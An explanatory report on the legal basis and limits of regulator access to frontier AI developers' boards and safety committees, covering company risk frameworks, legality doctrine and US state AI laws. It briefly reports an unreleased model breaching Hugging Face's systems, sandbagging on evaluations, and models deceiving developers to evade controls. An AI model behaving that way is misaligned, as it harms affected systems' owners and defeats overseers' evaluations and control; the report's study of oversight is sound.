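# Regulator access to frontier AI developers' boards and safety committees: legal basis and limits

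## What counts as access to a board or safety committee?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). Before such a company releases a new model, its staff test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Executives, and sometimes directors, then decide, usually in private, whether the results are acceptable and the planned safeguards are good enough. Regulator access means that a public body with supervisory or enforcement functions over the company can follow that decision from the inside, by reading a committee's papers or sending an official to its meetings.

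The value of access depends on which body the official can observe. A board of directors is legally responsible for governing the company. A board committee is a group of directors who handle one subject for the board. A management safety group consists of employees whom executives appoint and can overrule. "Safety committee" can mean either a board committee or a management group, although their powers differ considerably.

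### Who decides on a release

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe the usual work of a board at a venture-backed company as hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay and budgets, and advising on long-term strategy. They do not list the release of a particular product. A release goes to the board only where a law or the company's own rules require it.

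Anthropic sets out those rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Staff experts draft a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models and the case for continuing to develop and deploy them, and colleagues comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", meaning that the company's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models already create.

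Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release, and its duty to notify the board is tied to that report. An official who asked to attend "the board meeting on the new model" might therefore be asking for a meeting that the policy does not require.

OpenAI's process has more stages. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a management group whose members the executives appoint for one-year terms. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. A separate Safeguards Report covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. After reviewing both reports, the SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. It has no veto, because the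 chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and may do so without the SAG's participation.

A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees that decision. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the SSC belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure. The SSC can review decisions and require reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision. A regulator who attended only SSC meetings would therefore mostly see directors examining a choice that rests with the chief executive. Attending only the SAG would let the regulator hear the technical argument but not see an executive accept the risk.

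These arrangements also change. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC, it mixed the two types of committee. Four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sat with five senior technical staff and advised the full board. A few months later, in its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee, which executives brief on the safety evaluations for major releases. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the division of labour could shift again.

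OpenAI has more than one board that matters. Its Irish subsidiary is the provider of its most capable models in the European Union, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. General company law does not require one now, so a regulator cannot count on there being a committee to visit.

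### Six forms of access

The lightest form of access is receiving reports. A report contains the company's conclusion and its reasons, which can be substantial. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports include Anthropic's reasoning for continuing development and deployment. OpenAI has committed to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. But the company chooses what to include, and the published version may omit sensitive parts.

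A regulator with minutes and meeting papers can check the company's account against what the decision-makers had in front of them. At Anthropic, the board's file includes internal feedback from staff who review the Risk Report for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. A regulator could learn from such papers, for example, that an evaluator had called a test unreliable and that the warning had reached the directors. Minutes are less informative than they sound, however, because the company drafts them, often with possible litigation in mind, and many contain little beyond the decision and the names of those present.

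To find out whether anyone took the warning seriously, a regulator has to question people. A chair can explain why the committee preferred one reading of an ambiguous result, what would have changed its mind, and whether the members had read the annexes. But the people answering already know how things turned out and have probably spoken to a lawyer. The regulator may not even know whom to question. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the Preparedness Framework does not identify the members of the SAG.

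An official who attends a meeting on request does not have to rely on anyone's memory of it. The official hears objections that members raise and then drop, and notices if the committee spends ten minutes on the safety results and an hour on the launch date. The official learns this while the decision is still open. In practice, however, the regulator can ask to attend only if it knows that the meeting is taking place and that it matters.

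A standing observer has a right to attend every meeting and usually receives the papers, but has no vote. How the law treats such a person is a separate and difficult question. Regular attendance makes it easier for the observer to compare meetings than it is for an occasional visitor. After a year, for example, the observer can tell if the committee is interpreting a threshold more loosely than it did in the spring, or if a follow-up study that management promised never came back to the agenda.

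Appointing a member is the strongest form of access, because a member votes and can press management for information that nobody has put before the committee. Anthropic's trust, a private body, has a similar power. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a trust of five members with no financial stake in the company, who can select and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. But a power to appoint does not by itself keep the appointing body informed. According to Anthropic (2026), the company made regular briefings of the trust a formal requirement in April 2026 and also authorised the trust to request external review of Risk Reports, measures that would be of little use if the trust learned everything it needed from its directors.

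Even the broadest of these forms of access is limited by what the board or committee itself knows. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board"; Fan and Nguyen recount that he returned as chief executive five days later. If the directors' complaint was fair, a regulator attending board meetings would have had the same gaps in its knowledge.

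### Supervising decisions and testing models

A regulator with access to a governing body finds out what the decision-makers knew and how they weighed it. None of the six forms of access involves running the model, which is how a tester finds out what it can do and how easily a user can get round its safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows why knowing a model's test results cannot replace knowing how the safety committee reasoned. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) forms a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. When it assesses safeguards, it also considers whether other developers have already released models with similar capabilities. OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI acknowledges the change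 publicly and that it stays more protective than the competitor. An outside laboratory could therefore reproduce every one of OpenAI's tests without learning whether a competitor's launch had changed the decision.

A committee can also deliberate carefully over the results of a faulty test. Some models may perform differently under evaluation than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If the committee did not suspect this, its minutes would contain no sign of it, and only further study of the model would reveal it.

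Developers already admit some outsiders for testing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, meaning roughly whether the models behave as their developers intend. The protocols provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and for discussions with employees. This is close access, but it differs from giving a public official a seat at OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because the assessors are private bodies and their announced subject is the models and the controls around them.

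In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should often address a developer's procedures and activities as well as the properties of its models, because some risks do not lie in the model at all. Their examples are the handling of secret algorithmic advances and the monitoring of insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. They also think the chief task of regulation, at least for now, may be to help policymakers and the public understand risks that experts still disagree about. These arguments support some kind of view into the company but do not settle how intrusive it should be, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which specific requirements a law should contain.

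### A request to attend

Suppose a frontier developer's tests indicate that a new model has reached the critical threshold, the highest level in the company's own risk framework. Its safety committee, in this case a board committee that can approve or block the release, will meet next week to decide. A regulator hears about the meeting and asks to attend it, read the minutes and question the chair.

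The company is invented, but the situation is plausible. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to count as critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, without human help. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had determined that a forthcoming system called Astra may have reached the critical threshold. The invented committee has a more direct say over release than the framework gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The 2025 version of the framework would also require OpenAI to halt further development of a critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so at OpenAI the hard decision could come well before any release meeting.

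A regulator might make the request because published frameworks leave so much to judgment. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a reporter asked OpenAI whether the models involved had met its critical standard. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that the company did not answer that question and pointed instead to a review overseen by the SSC. One expert told the magazine that on a plain reading the models had met the standard, but the wording of the threshold also left room for dispute. An official at the committee's meeting would hear how the company interprets its threshold before the model is released. The minutes would show whether the company's public explanation matched its recorded reasons, and the chair could explain any difference.

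The company may have several reasons to hesitate. Anthropic says it may redact a public Risk Report to comply with legal duties, protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or withhold information that someone could use to cause harm. A committee's papers on a critical model might raise all of these concerns, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Directors may also speak less freely in front of an official whose agency could later bring a case against the company, or may settle the difficult points before the meeting. Some of the discussion may be legal advice, which the company will want to keep confidential. A request that arrives days before a launch may also cause delays. Or the company may refuse simply because it believes that no law requires it to agree.

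## Why does a regulator need a legal power, and when is the company's consent enough?

If a company refuses access, the regulator can insist only if a law entitles it to, because a public body may act only within the powers that the law gives it. Lawyers call this principle legality. The company needs no specific legal right to refuse, since a private company may do anything that the law does not forbid. Lawyers call a public body's act outside its powers *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), and a court can set it aside even if it was sensible and well meant.

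A regulator's request to attend a meeting rarely raises a legal problem, because the company is free to refuse. American, EU and British law all require a legal basis for an order to admit an official, but they differ over where the regulator may find one and how broadly courts will interpret it.

### Legality in three systems

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. For forty years, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, a judge who found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was a permissible one. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so an agency with a plausible reading loses if the company's reading is better. The Court thought deference least appropriate in disputes about how far an agency's own power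 extends, and a dispute over whether a regulator may sit in on a company's meetings would be of that kind.

A judge may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has kept it since. Congress can also explicitly grant discretion, for example by letting an agency take "appropriate" measures. The court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. The ruling is based on the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so state courts follow their own rules when they interpret a state's AI law.

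EU institutions have only the powers that the treaties and the legislation made under them provide. The leading case on how this applies to companies began in January 1987, when officials of the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, tried to inspect the German chemicals company Hoechst over a suspected plastics cartel. Hoechst refused, calling the inspection an unlawful search. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that any intervention by public authorities in the private activities of a person or company must have a legal basis and be justified on grounds laid down by law. It treated protection against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention as a general principle of EU law.

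Hoechst still lost, because a regulation gave the Commission the power to inspect. The company had to pay 1,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for each day it refused, 55,000 in all. It asked for a reduction, arguing that it had only been defending a lawful procedure. The Court declined because everyone must treat an official measure as effective until a court annuls or suspends it. A developer that receives a binding order therefore takes a risk if it refuses and waits for a court to rule in its favour.

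In the UK, whether a request needs a statutory basis depends partly on who makes it. A regulator that Parliament created, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, has only the powers that statute gives it. Ministers act for the Crown, which no statute created, and they claim some freedom to act without statutory authority. The usual authority for that claim is a 1945 memorandum by a government lawyer, Sir Granville Ram, who advised that a minister may use any power the Crown has unless a statute rules it out. The Treasury later turned his advice into a "Ram doctrine", under which ministers can do anything a natural person can do unless legislation limits them. Human rights law, judicial review and the existing rights of private persons also restrict ministers, whether or not a statute mentions the subject. In *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), the House of Lords Constitution Committee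 called the doctrine inaccurate and wanted the government to stop using it. The Treasury then removed it from its guidance, as a minister told the House of Lords in the debate *Pre-emption of Parliament* (2014).

British courts have not settled how far the government can act without statutory authority. In *Malone* (1979), a judge held that officials could tap a telephone without such authority because no English law forbade it. The European Court of Human Rights found in 1984 that the practice violated the right to private life because the law governing it was so unclear. The Court of Appeal later let the health secretary keep a list of people unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one. A private person could have kept the same list, and keeping it did not in itself interfere with anyone's rights. In 2008 Lord Justice Carnwath, in the same court, doubted whether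 comparing ministers with private persons helped. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *New London College* (2013) that ministers have some general administrative powers of this kind, but did not define their extent.

The controversy has limited bearing on access to a safety committee. Even on the most generous version of the doctrine, a minister has only the freedom of a private person, and a company can refuse a private person who asks to sit in on its board meeting. The doctrine makes a difference only if the company agrees. A minister can then probably attend without a statutory power, whereas a statutory regulator must still show that attending serves one of its functions.

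### Does a power to demand information include a power to attend?

Regulatory statutes often give the regulator an information power, which lets it demand documents or answers. A regulator with such a power might argue that a meeting is another source of information.

The wording of a power to demand documents and answers suggests that it does not cover attending meetings. A document is something the company holds or can produce, and an answer is a reply to a question. An official who sits through a meeting hears whatever people say, including things nobody thought to ask about, and may change what they say by being there. Attendance is therefore a different kind of intrusion from obtaining the minutes.

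Legislators also tend to list such powers separately. The regulation in *Hoechst* let Commission officials examine business records, copy them, ask for oral explanations on the spot, and enter premises. If the power to examine records had included a power to enter premises, the drafters would not have needed to list both. A court interpreting a statute that granted only the power to examine records would probably not add a power of entry, let alone a right to listen to directors deliberate. Statutes in some other industries expressly let a supervisor attend board meetings, so a company can argue that a legislature that wanted this result would have said so.

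*Loper Bright* and its companion case, *Relentless*, test how far that last argument goes, because both concerned official observers. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US fisheries statute, allows a fishery plan to require that vessels carry observers who collect data. It requires three groups of vessels to pay for their observers but does not mention the Atlantic herring fleet. The National Marine Fisheries Service still made herring boat owners pay for some of theirs, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, which could reduce an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 per cent. The owners argued that Congress had known how to charge for observers and had not done so here. One appeal judge agreed with them in a 2022 dissent.

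After the Supreme Court sent the companion case back, the trial judge, Smith, rejected the owners' argument. He ruled in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* in July 2025 that a power to impose other measures "necessary and appropriate" for conservation was broad enough to cover the charge. He added that the Act punishes owners who fail to pay for required observer services, which would make little sense if Congress had not expected owners to pay. The owners appealed, and their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, in *NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Rule Requiring Fishermen to Pay* (2026), deny any general norm that regulated companies pay such costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

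If Smith's ruling stands, express grants of a power elsewhere will not prevent a regulator from relying on a broad residual clause in its own statute. But the vessel owners' years of litigation concerned only who should pay for the observers. They never disputed that observers could come aboard, because Congress had expressly provided for that. A regulator that relied on an information power to attend meetings would be asking the court to infer the right to attend itself. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), an advocacy group supporting the owners, argues that even an express power to place monitors on vessels does not include a power to make fishermen pay their salaries. A judge who read statutes that strictly would be unlikely to interpret a power to obtain documents as a right to attend committee meetings.

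The regulator's best reply is that no statute can spell out every step an official may take, so an express power includes whatever is needed to use it. Few people object to this in principle. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge and a critic of the Ram doctrine, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that he did not object to government doing things reasonably ancillary to its explicit functions. In *Hoechst*, for example, the regulation mentioned entering premises but not searching them. The Court held that entry would serve no useful purpose if officials could ask only for papers they could already identify, so the right to enter implied a power to search. By analogy, a regulator responsible for checking how developers handle dangerous models could argue that minutes record too little and questions come too late, so it cannot do its job unless it hears the discussion.

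The analogy is weaker than it looks, because officials' power to enter a building would have been nearly worthless if they could not search it. A regulator that can demand a committee's papers and question the company already has valuable powers, even if attending the committee's meetings would add to them. The usefulness of attending is not enough to give the regulator a power to do so, since nearly any power would be useful to a regulator.

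The Court in *Hoechst* also limited the implied power. Commission officials could not use force, and they could not search without management's permission. If the company resisted, they needed help from the national authorities and had to follow national procedure. The Frankfurt court refused the first application for a warrant because it had seen no facts to support the suspicion. The inspection did not take place until April, more than two months after the first attempt.

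An express power of entry would bring the regulator closer to observing a committee meeting. An official with the powers in *Hoechst* could arrive on the day, ask for the papers and seek an explanation from the chair. But the committee could adjourn, and a right to enter a room probably does not oblige the people in it to continue a confidential discussion. If the regulator has only a power to require information, with no residual clause, the company has the better argument.

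### The state's old right to inspect corporations

An older idea, called visitorial power, might let a regulator get round the wording of its statute. In English law, the founder of a college or charity could appoint a "visitor" to inspect the institution and correct abuses. American lawyers applied the same thinking to business corporations. A corporation exists because a government has granted it a charter, so the granting government could check how the corporation was using that privilege.

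In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of a company refused to give a federal grand jury the company's papers. An individual might have been able to refuse because the papers could incriminate him, but the US Supreme Court held that a corporation could not, because the state had created it and the legislature kept a right to find out whether it had exceeded its powers. The federal government could use this argument too, although a state had chartered the company. But the Court found the demand for papers far too broad.

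A century later, visitorial power came up again in a dispute about which government could supervise a bank. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Supreme Court Decides Cuomo v. The Clearing House Ass'n* (2009), recounts that New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wrote to several national banks in 2005 asking for information about their lending, to see whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The banks' trade association and their federal regulator sued, because federal law bars anyone from exercising visitorial powers over a national bank unless federal law authorises it.

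In *Cuomo v. The Clearing House Association, L. L. C.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that the attorney general could not issue his own subpoenas to the banks but could sue them in court for breaking state law. Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, summarised the majority's understanding of visitorial power as administrative oversight of a corporation, including the inspection of its books and records on demand.

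A regulator with the power to inspect can examine a company's records without accusing anyone, but one that can only sue has to file a case and obtain evidence through the court. It would get the safety committee's minutes long after the model went on sale.

Little of visitorial power survives as an independent source of authority. In banking, it still determines who may inspect. Elsewhere, statutes with specific inspection and information powers have largely replaced it, although *Hale* still helps explain why companies have less protection than individuals when the state seeks their records. Both *Hale* and *Cuomo* concerned information and papers, not an official's presence at a board meeting. A regulator that claimed a right to attend board meetings on this basis today would be asking a court to extend a nineteenth-century idea to a new kind of access, and the judge would probably ask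 which statute authorizes it.

### When the company agrees

Consent removes most of these difficulties, because an official whom the company has invited is not forcing anything on it. But consent does not widen the regulator's remit, so an agency with no authority to supervise AI does not gain it when a developer invites it to a meeting.

The invitation has to come from someone entitled to give it. *Hoechst* refers to the permission of a company's management without explaining who that is, so who can give permission depends on company law and the company's own rules. A board normally controls who attends its meetings. A board committee can usually decide within the terms that the board has set, but a chair who agrees without consulting the other members may not have the authority to do so. For a management safety group, the chief executive's agreement should normally be enough. In a corporate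 group, the parent company's consent does not automatically cover a subsidiary with its own directors, such as OpenAI's in Ireland. A careful regulator would ask for a written invitation from the board, or from someone the board has authorised, that names the meetings and papers it covers.

A company that has only consented to an official attending a meeting can generally withdraw its consent, even partway through, and the official then has to leave. The official will still know what was said before that, so the two sides would do well to agree beforehand who may keep notes and how the regulator may use them. But if the company has promised access in a binding agreement, for example to settle an investigation, that agreement is the legal basis for access, and withdrawing is a breach.

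Companies cannot always easily tell whether cooperation is voluntary. Under the regulation in *Hoechst*, a company was free to turn away Commission officials who arrived with only a written authorisation, but risked a daily penalty if they had a formal decision. A developer that receives an official-looking letter should therefore check which kind of document it is before treating the visit as compulsory.

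Consent is harder to rely on when a developer may have agreed because it fears what the regulator will do otherwise. US courts have dealt with such pressure mainly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent notices to book distributors about publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but distributors who received the notices had reason to fear prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unlawful coercion. According to the law firm Rieders Travis, the Court considered the commission's authority, the content of its communications and how the distributor reacted.

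The Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, sent guidance letters to banks and insurers. According to FindLaw, the letters encouraged the firms to consider the reputational risks of doing business with gun rights organisations. The NRA claimed that the letters were part of a campaign to make the firms cut ties with it because of its views. All nine justices allowed the claim to proceed, without deciding whether Vullo had done what the NRA alleged. *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that the Court had to assume the allegations were true at that early stage.

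The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) says that courts have to distinguish convincing from coercing. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* reports that the justices wrote approvingly of four factors from the lower court: the official's choice of words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

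These decisions forbid officials to use threats to punish or suppress speech, so they do not apply directly to a regulator that requests a seat only to listen. The factors are still a sensible guide to whether a developer's consent was real. Treating every request from a powerful regulator as coercion would go too far, because supervisors could then never ask for anything informally. If the regulator writes "we would find it useful to attend, and you are free to decline", the company has a choice. If it adds that it will remember a refusal when it decides an unrelated investigation, the company has little choice left. The regulator would then struggle to rely on the company's consent and would need a legal power.

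### The request under an invented statute

Most requests of this kind can be settled by asking which body is acting, what power it is using, whether the wording of that power covers meetings, and what procedure it requires. Suppose the regulator in the example works under a new AI statute. The regulator may require a frontier developer, by written notice, to provide documents or answers that it reasonably needs to assess a model's risks. The notice must state its subject and purpose, and the company has fourteen days to comply. The statute gives no power of entry and has no clause about other necessary measures.

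The regulator is a statutory body, so it cannot claim the freedom to act without a specific legal power, as British ministers do. It has an information power, and a model that has reached the critical threshold clearly falls within that power's purpose.

The text covers the request for minutes and committee papers, since these are documents. The regulator can also demand to know why the committee accepted a particular test result, but the duty to answer is the company's, and it may prefer to send a written reply that its lawyers have checked. Without a power to summon individuals, the regulator probably cannot make the chair sit for an interview. The text does not cover attendance at meetings.

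The procedure is also too slow. The committee meets next week, and the company has fourteen days to respond to a notice. Even if the regulator sends the notice today, the company can lawfully hand over the papers a week after the committee has decided, and the minutes will not exist until the meeting is over. If the regulator wants to hear the discussion, it will have to ask the committee for an invitation, which the committee can refuse.

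## What can regulators in the United States demand from a developer's board or safety committee today?

No American statute written for frontier developers gives officials the right to attend a board or safety committee meeting. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and send certain reports to the state. To get a committee's minutes or question its chair, officials have to rely on older investigative powers, usually after a decision has been made. The federal government's arrangements for frontier AI are voluntary.

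The three state laws apply to much the same companies. Each covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The Act requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds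 of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Two of the ten topics that the framework must cover concern the people who make decisions. The company must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices make sure that staff follow the framework. The Act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require a company to have a safety committee, name its members, or publish its minutes.

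A developer must follow the framework it publishes. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that a committee will review every major release, a major release without that review is a breach. A developer could also bind itself by promising in its framework to let an official attend meetings. But it could later withdraw that promise, because the Act lets developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

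Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

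The committee meeting in the running example would not require an incident report, even though the model has reached the company's critical threshold. An incident under SB 53 involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify either, if nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model had not deceived its developer. The state would probably first learn of the committee's decision from the transparency report the company must publish by the day of release. That report summarizes the risk assessments and their results. If the company had already been using the model internally, the state might learn of the decision earlier from a quarterly summary.

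SB 53 does not allow the Office of Emergency Services to enter premises, interview staff, attend meetings or ask for the documents behind a developer's summary. The Office's only rule-making power under the Act is to accept certain federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. Courts must interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which could help the state in a dispute over whether a summary was complete, but the Act contains no inspection power that a court could extend to meetings.

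The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, may learn more from the company's employees than from its reports. A developer may not stop employees who manage the risk of critical incidents from giving the attorney general information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Such an employee who briefs the safety committee could therefore report what happened at a meeting, or warn the attorney general that one is coming.

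Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the disclosures, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share them with a director whom the employee has accused. Board papers at these companies should therefore contain a regular record of staff concerns and management's responses, and that record would be valuable to anyone who later obtained it.

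*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The first half of that description fits the Act better than the second. A state office that receives a summary and has no right to see the original can check whether the summary is consistent with the company's other statements, but not whether it fairly describes what the committee read. The same report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

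### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed an amendment that rewrote it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The duties are close to California's, but a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

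A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file with the office before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company's main owners and three contacts. One contact is responsible for receiving the government's inquiries, though naming that person does not oblige the company to answer every inquiry. The company must renew the statement every two years and risks a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a current one. The requirement resembles a licence, but the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets no safety test that a company must pass before it files.

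The Department of Financial Services examines banks and insurers under other statutes. The RAISE Act does not extend those examination powers to AI developers, and it has no clause on entry, interviews or attendance. Unlike its Californian counterpart, the office may adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

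The office could probably use that power to require a written account of each release decision, including who made it and what objections they considered. A rule requiring the minutes themselves would be easier to challenge, because the company could argue that a duty to report does not cover every internal record. A rule requiring the committee to admit an official would go further, since attending a meeting is neither reporting nor publication. The office could cite its general power to make rules, but that power is for implementing the Act's existing provisions, none of which concerns meetings.

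The Act's legislative history also favours the company. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final Act lets developers redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets, and requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years, but it does not expressly entitle the new office to see that version. If the office adopted a rule giving itself access to confidential committee papers, a company could argue that the legislature had considered and dropped a much smaller intrusion.

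### Illinois and the private auditor

Illinois comes closest to letting an outsider see a developer's internal decisions, but that outsider is a private auditor rather than a regulator. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Disclosure statements are due from that date. The duties to publish a framework and to commission a yearly independent audit begin on 1 January 2028, though the audit duty may begin later for a company that has only just become a large developer.

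The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and reporting. The audit report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has designated senior staff to carry them out and given those staff enough power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for this work. These would often include a safety committee's minutes, since it is hard to judge whether a senior safety officer has real power without knowing what happened when that officer objected to a release. The company may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. The Act does not mention interviews or attendance at meetings.

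Public officials see less. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If they ask for access to the report, they are entitled to see it only with the permitted redactions. The agency also receives summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months, and both the agency and the attorney general receive incident reports within 72 hours. The Act gives officials no power to enter the company's premises.

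Another clause suggests that the legislature expected officials to obtain more in some cases. It exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers from freedom of information requests when the agency or the attorney general holds them. The exemption does not create a right to demand these documents, but it implies that officials might lawfully obtain them in another way, such as by subpoena. It also weakens a company's argument that the Act's redaction rules were meant to keep such papers from the state altogether.

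### California's rules for private assessors

California added two laws on outside assessors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to an article reproduced in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). Those organisations can then test frontier models. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws probably take effect in 2027, because most California bills do so on 1 January of the year after signature (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

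According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. On that description, SB 813 and AB 1405 determine which private bodies may assess AI systems and do not give public officials access to a company's meetings. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but not to commission an audit. That could limit AB 1405's effect on frontier developers, because a 2025 version of the bill defined a "covered audit" as one required by state statute, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

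A registered auditor might also be unable to tell the state what it learned. A March 2026 version of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorisation, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Such a rule makes companies more willing to open their files, but regulators cannot count on the auditor for information.

### Investigations by attorneys general

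A state would normally obtain the minutes themselves through its attorney general. In California, sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code allow the head of a state department to investigate matters within the department's remit. The attorney general, who heads the state's Department of Justice, can use these powers to inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and summon witnesses to testify, without first suing over the suspected breach. If the company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the attorney general must ask a court to enforce it.

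New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. In Illinois, the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act lets the attorney general examine records and question people under oath about suspected deception. AI developers have no federal statute like the one that shielded national banks from state investigators in *Cuomo*.

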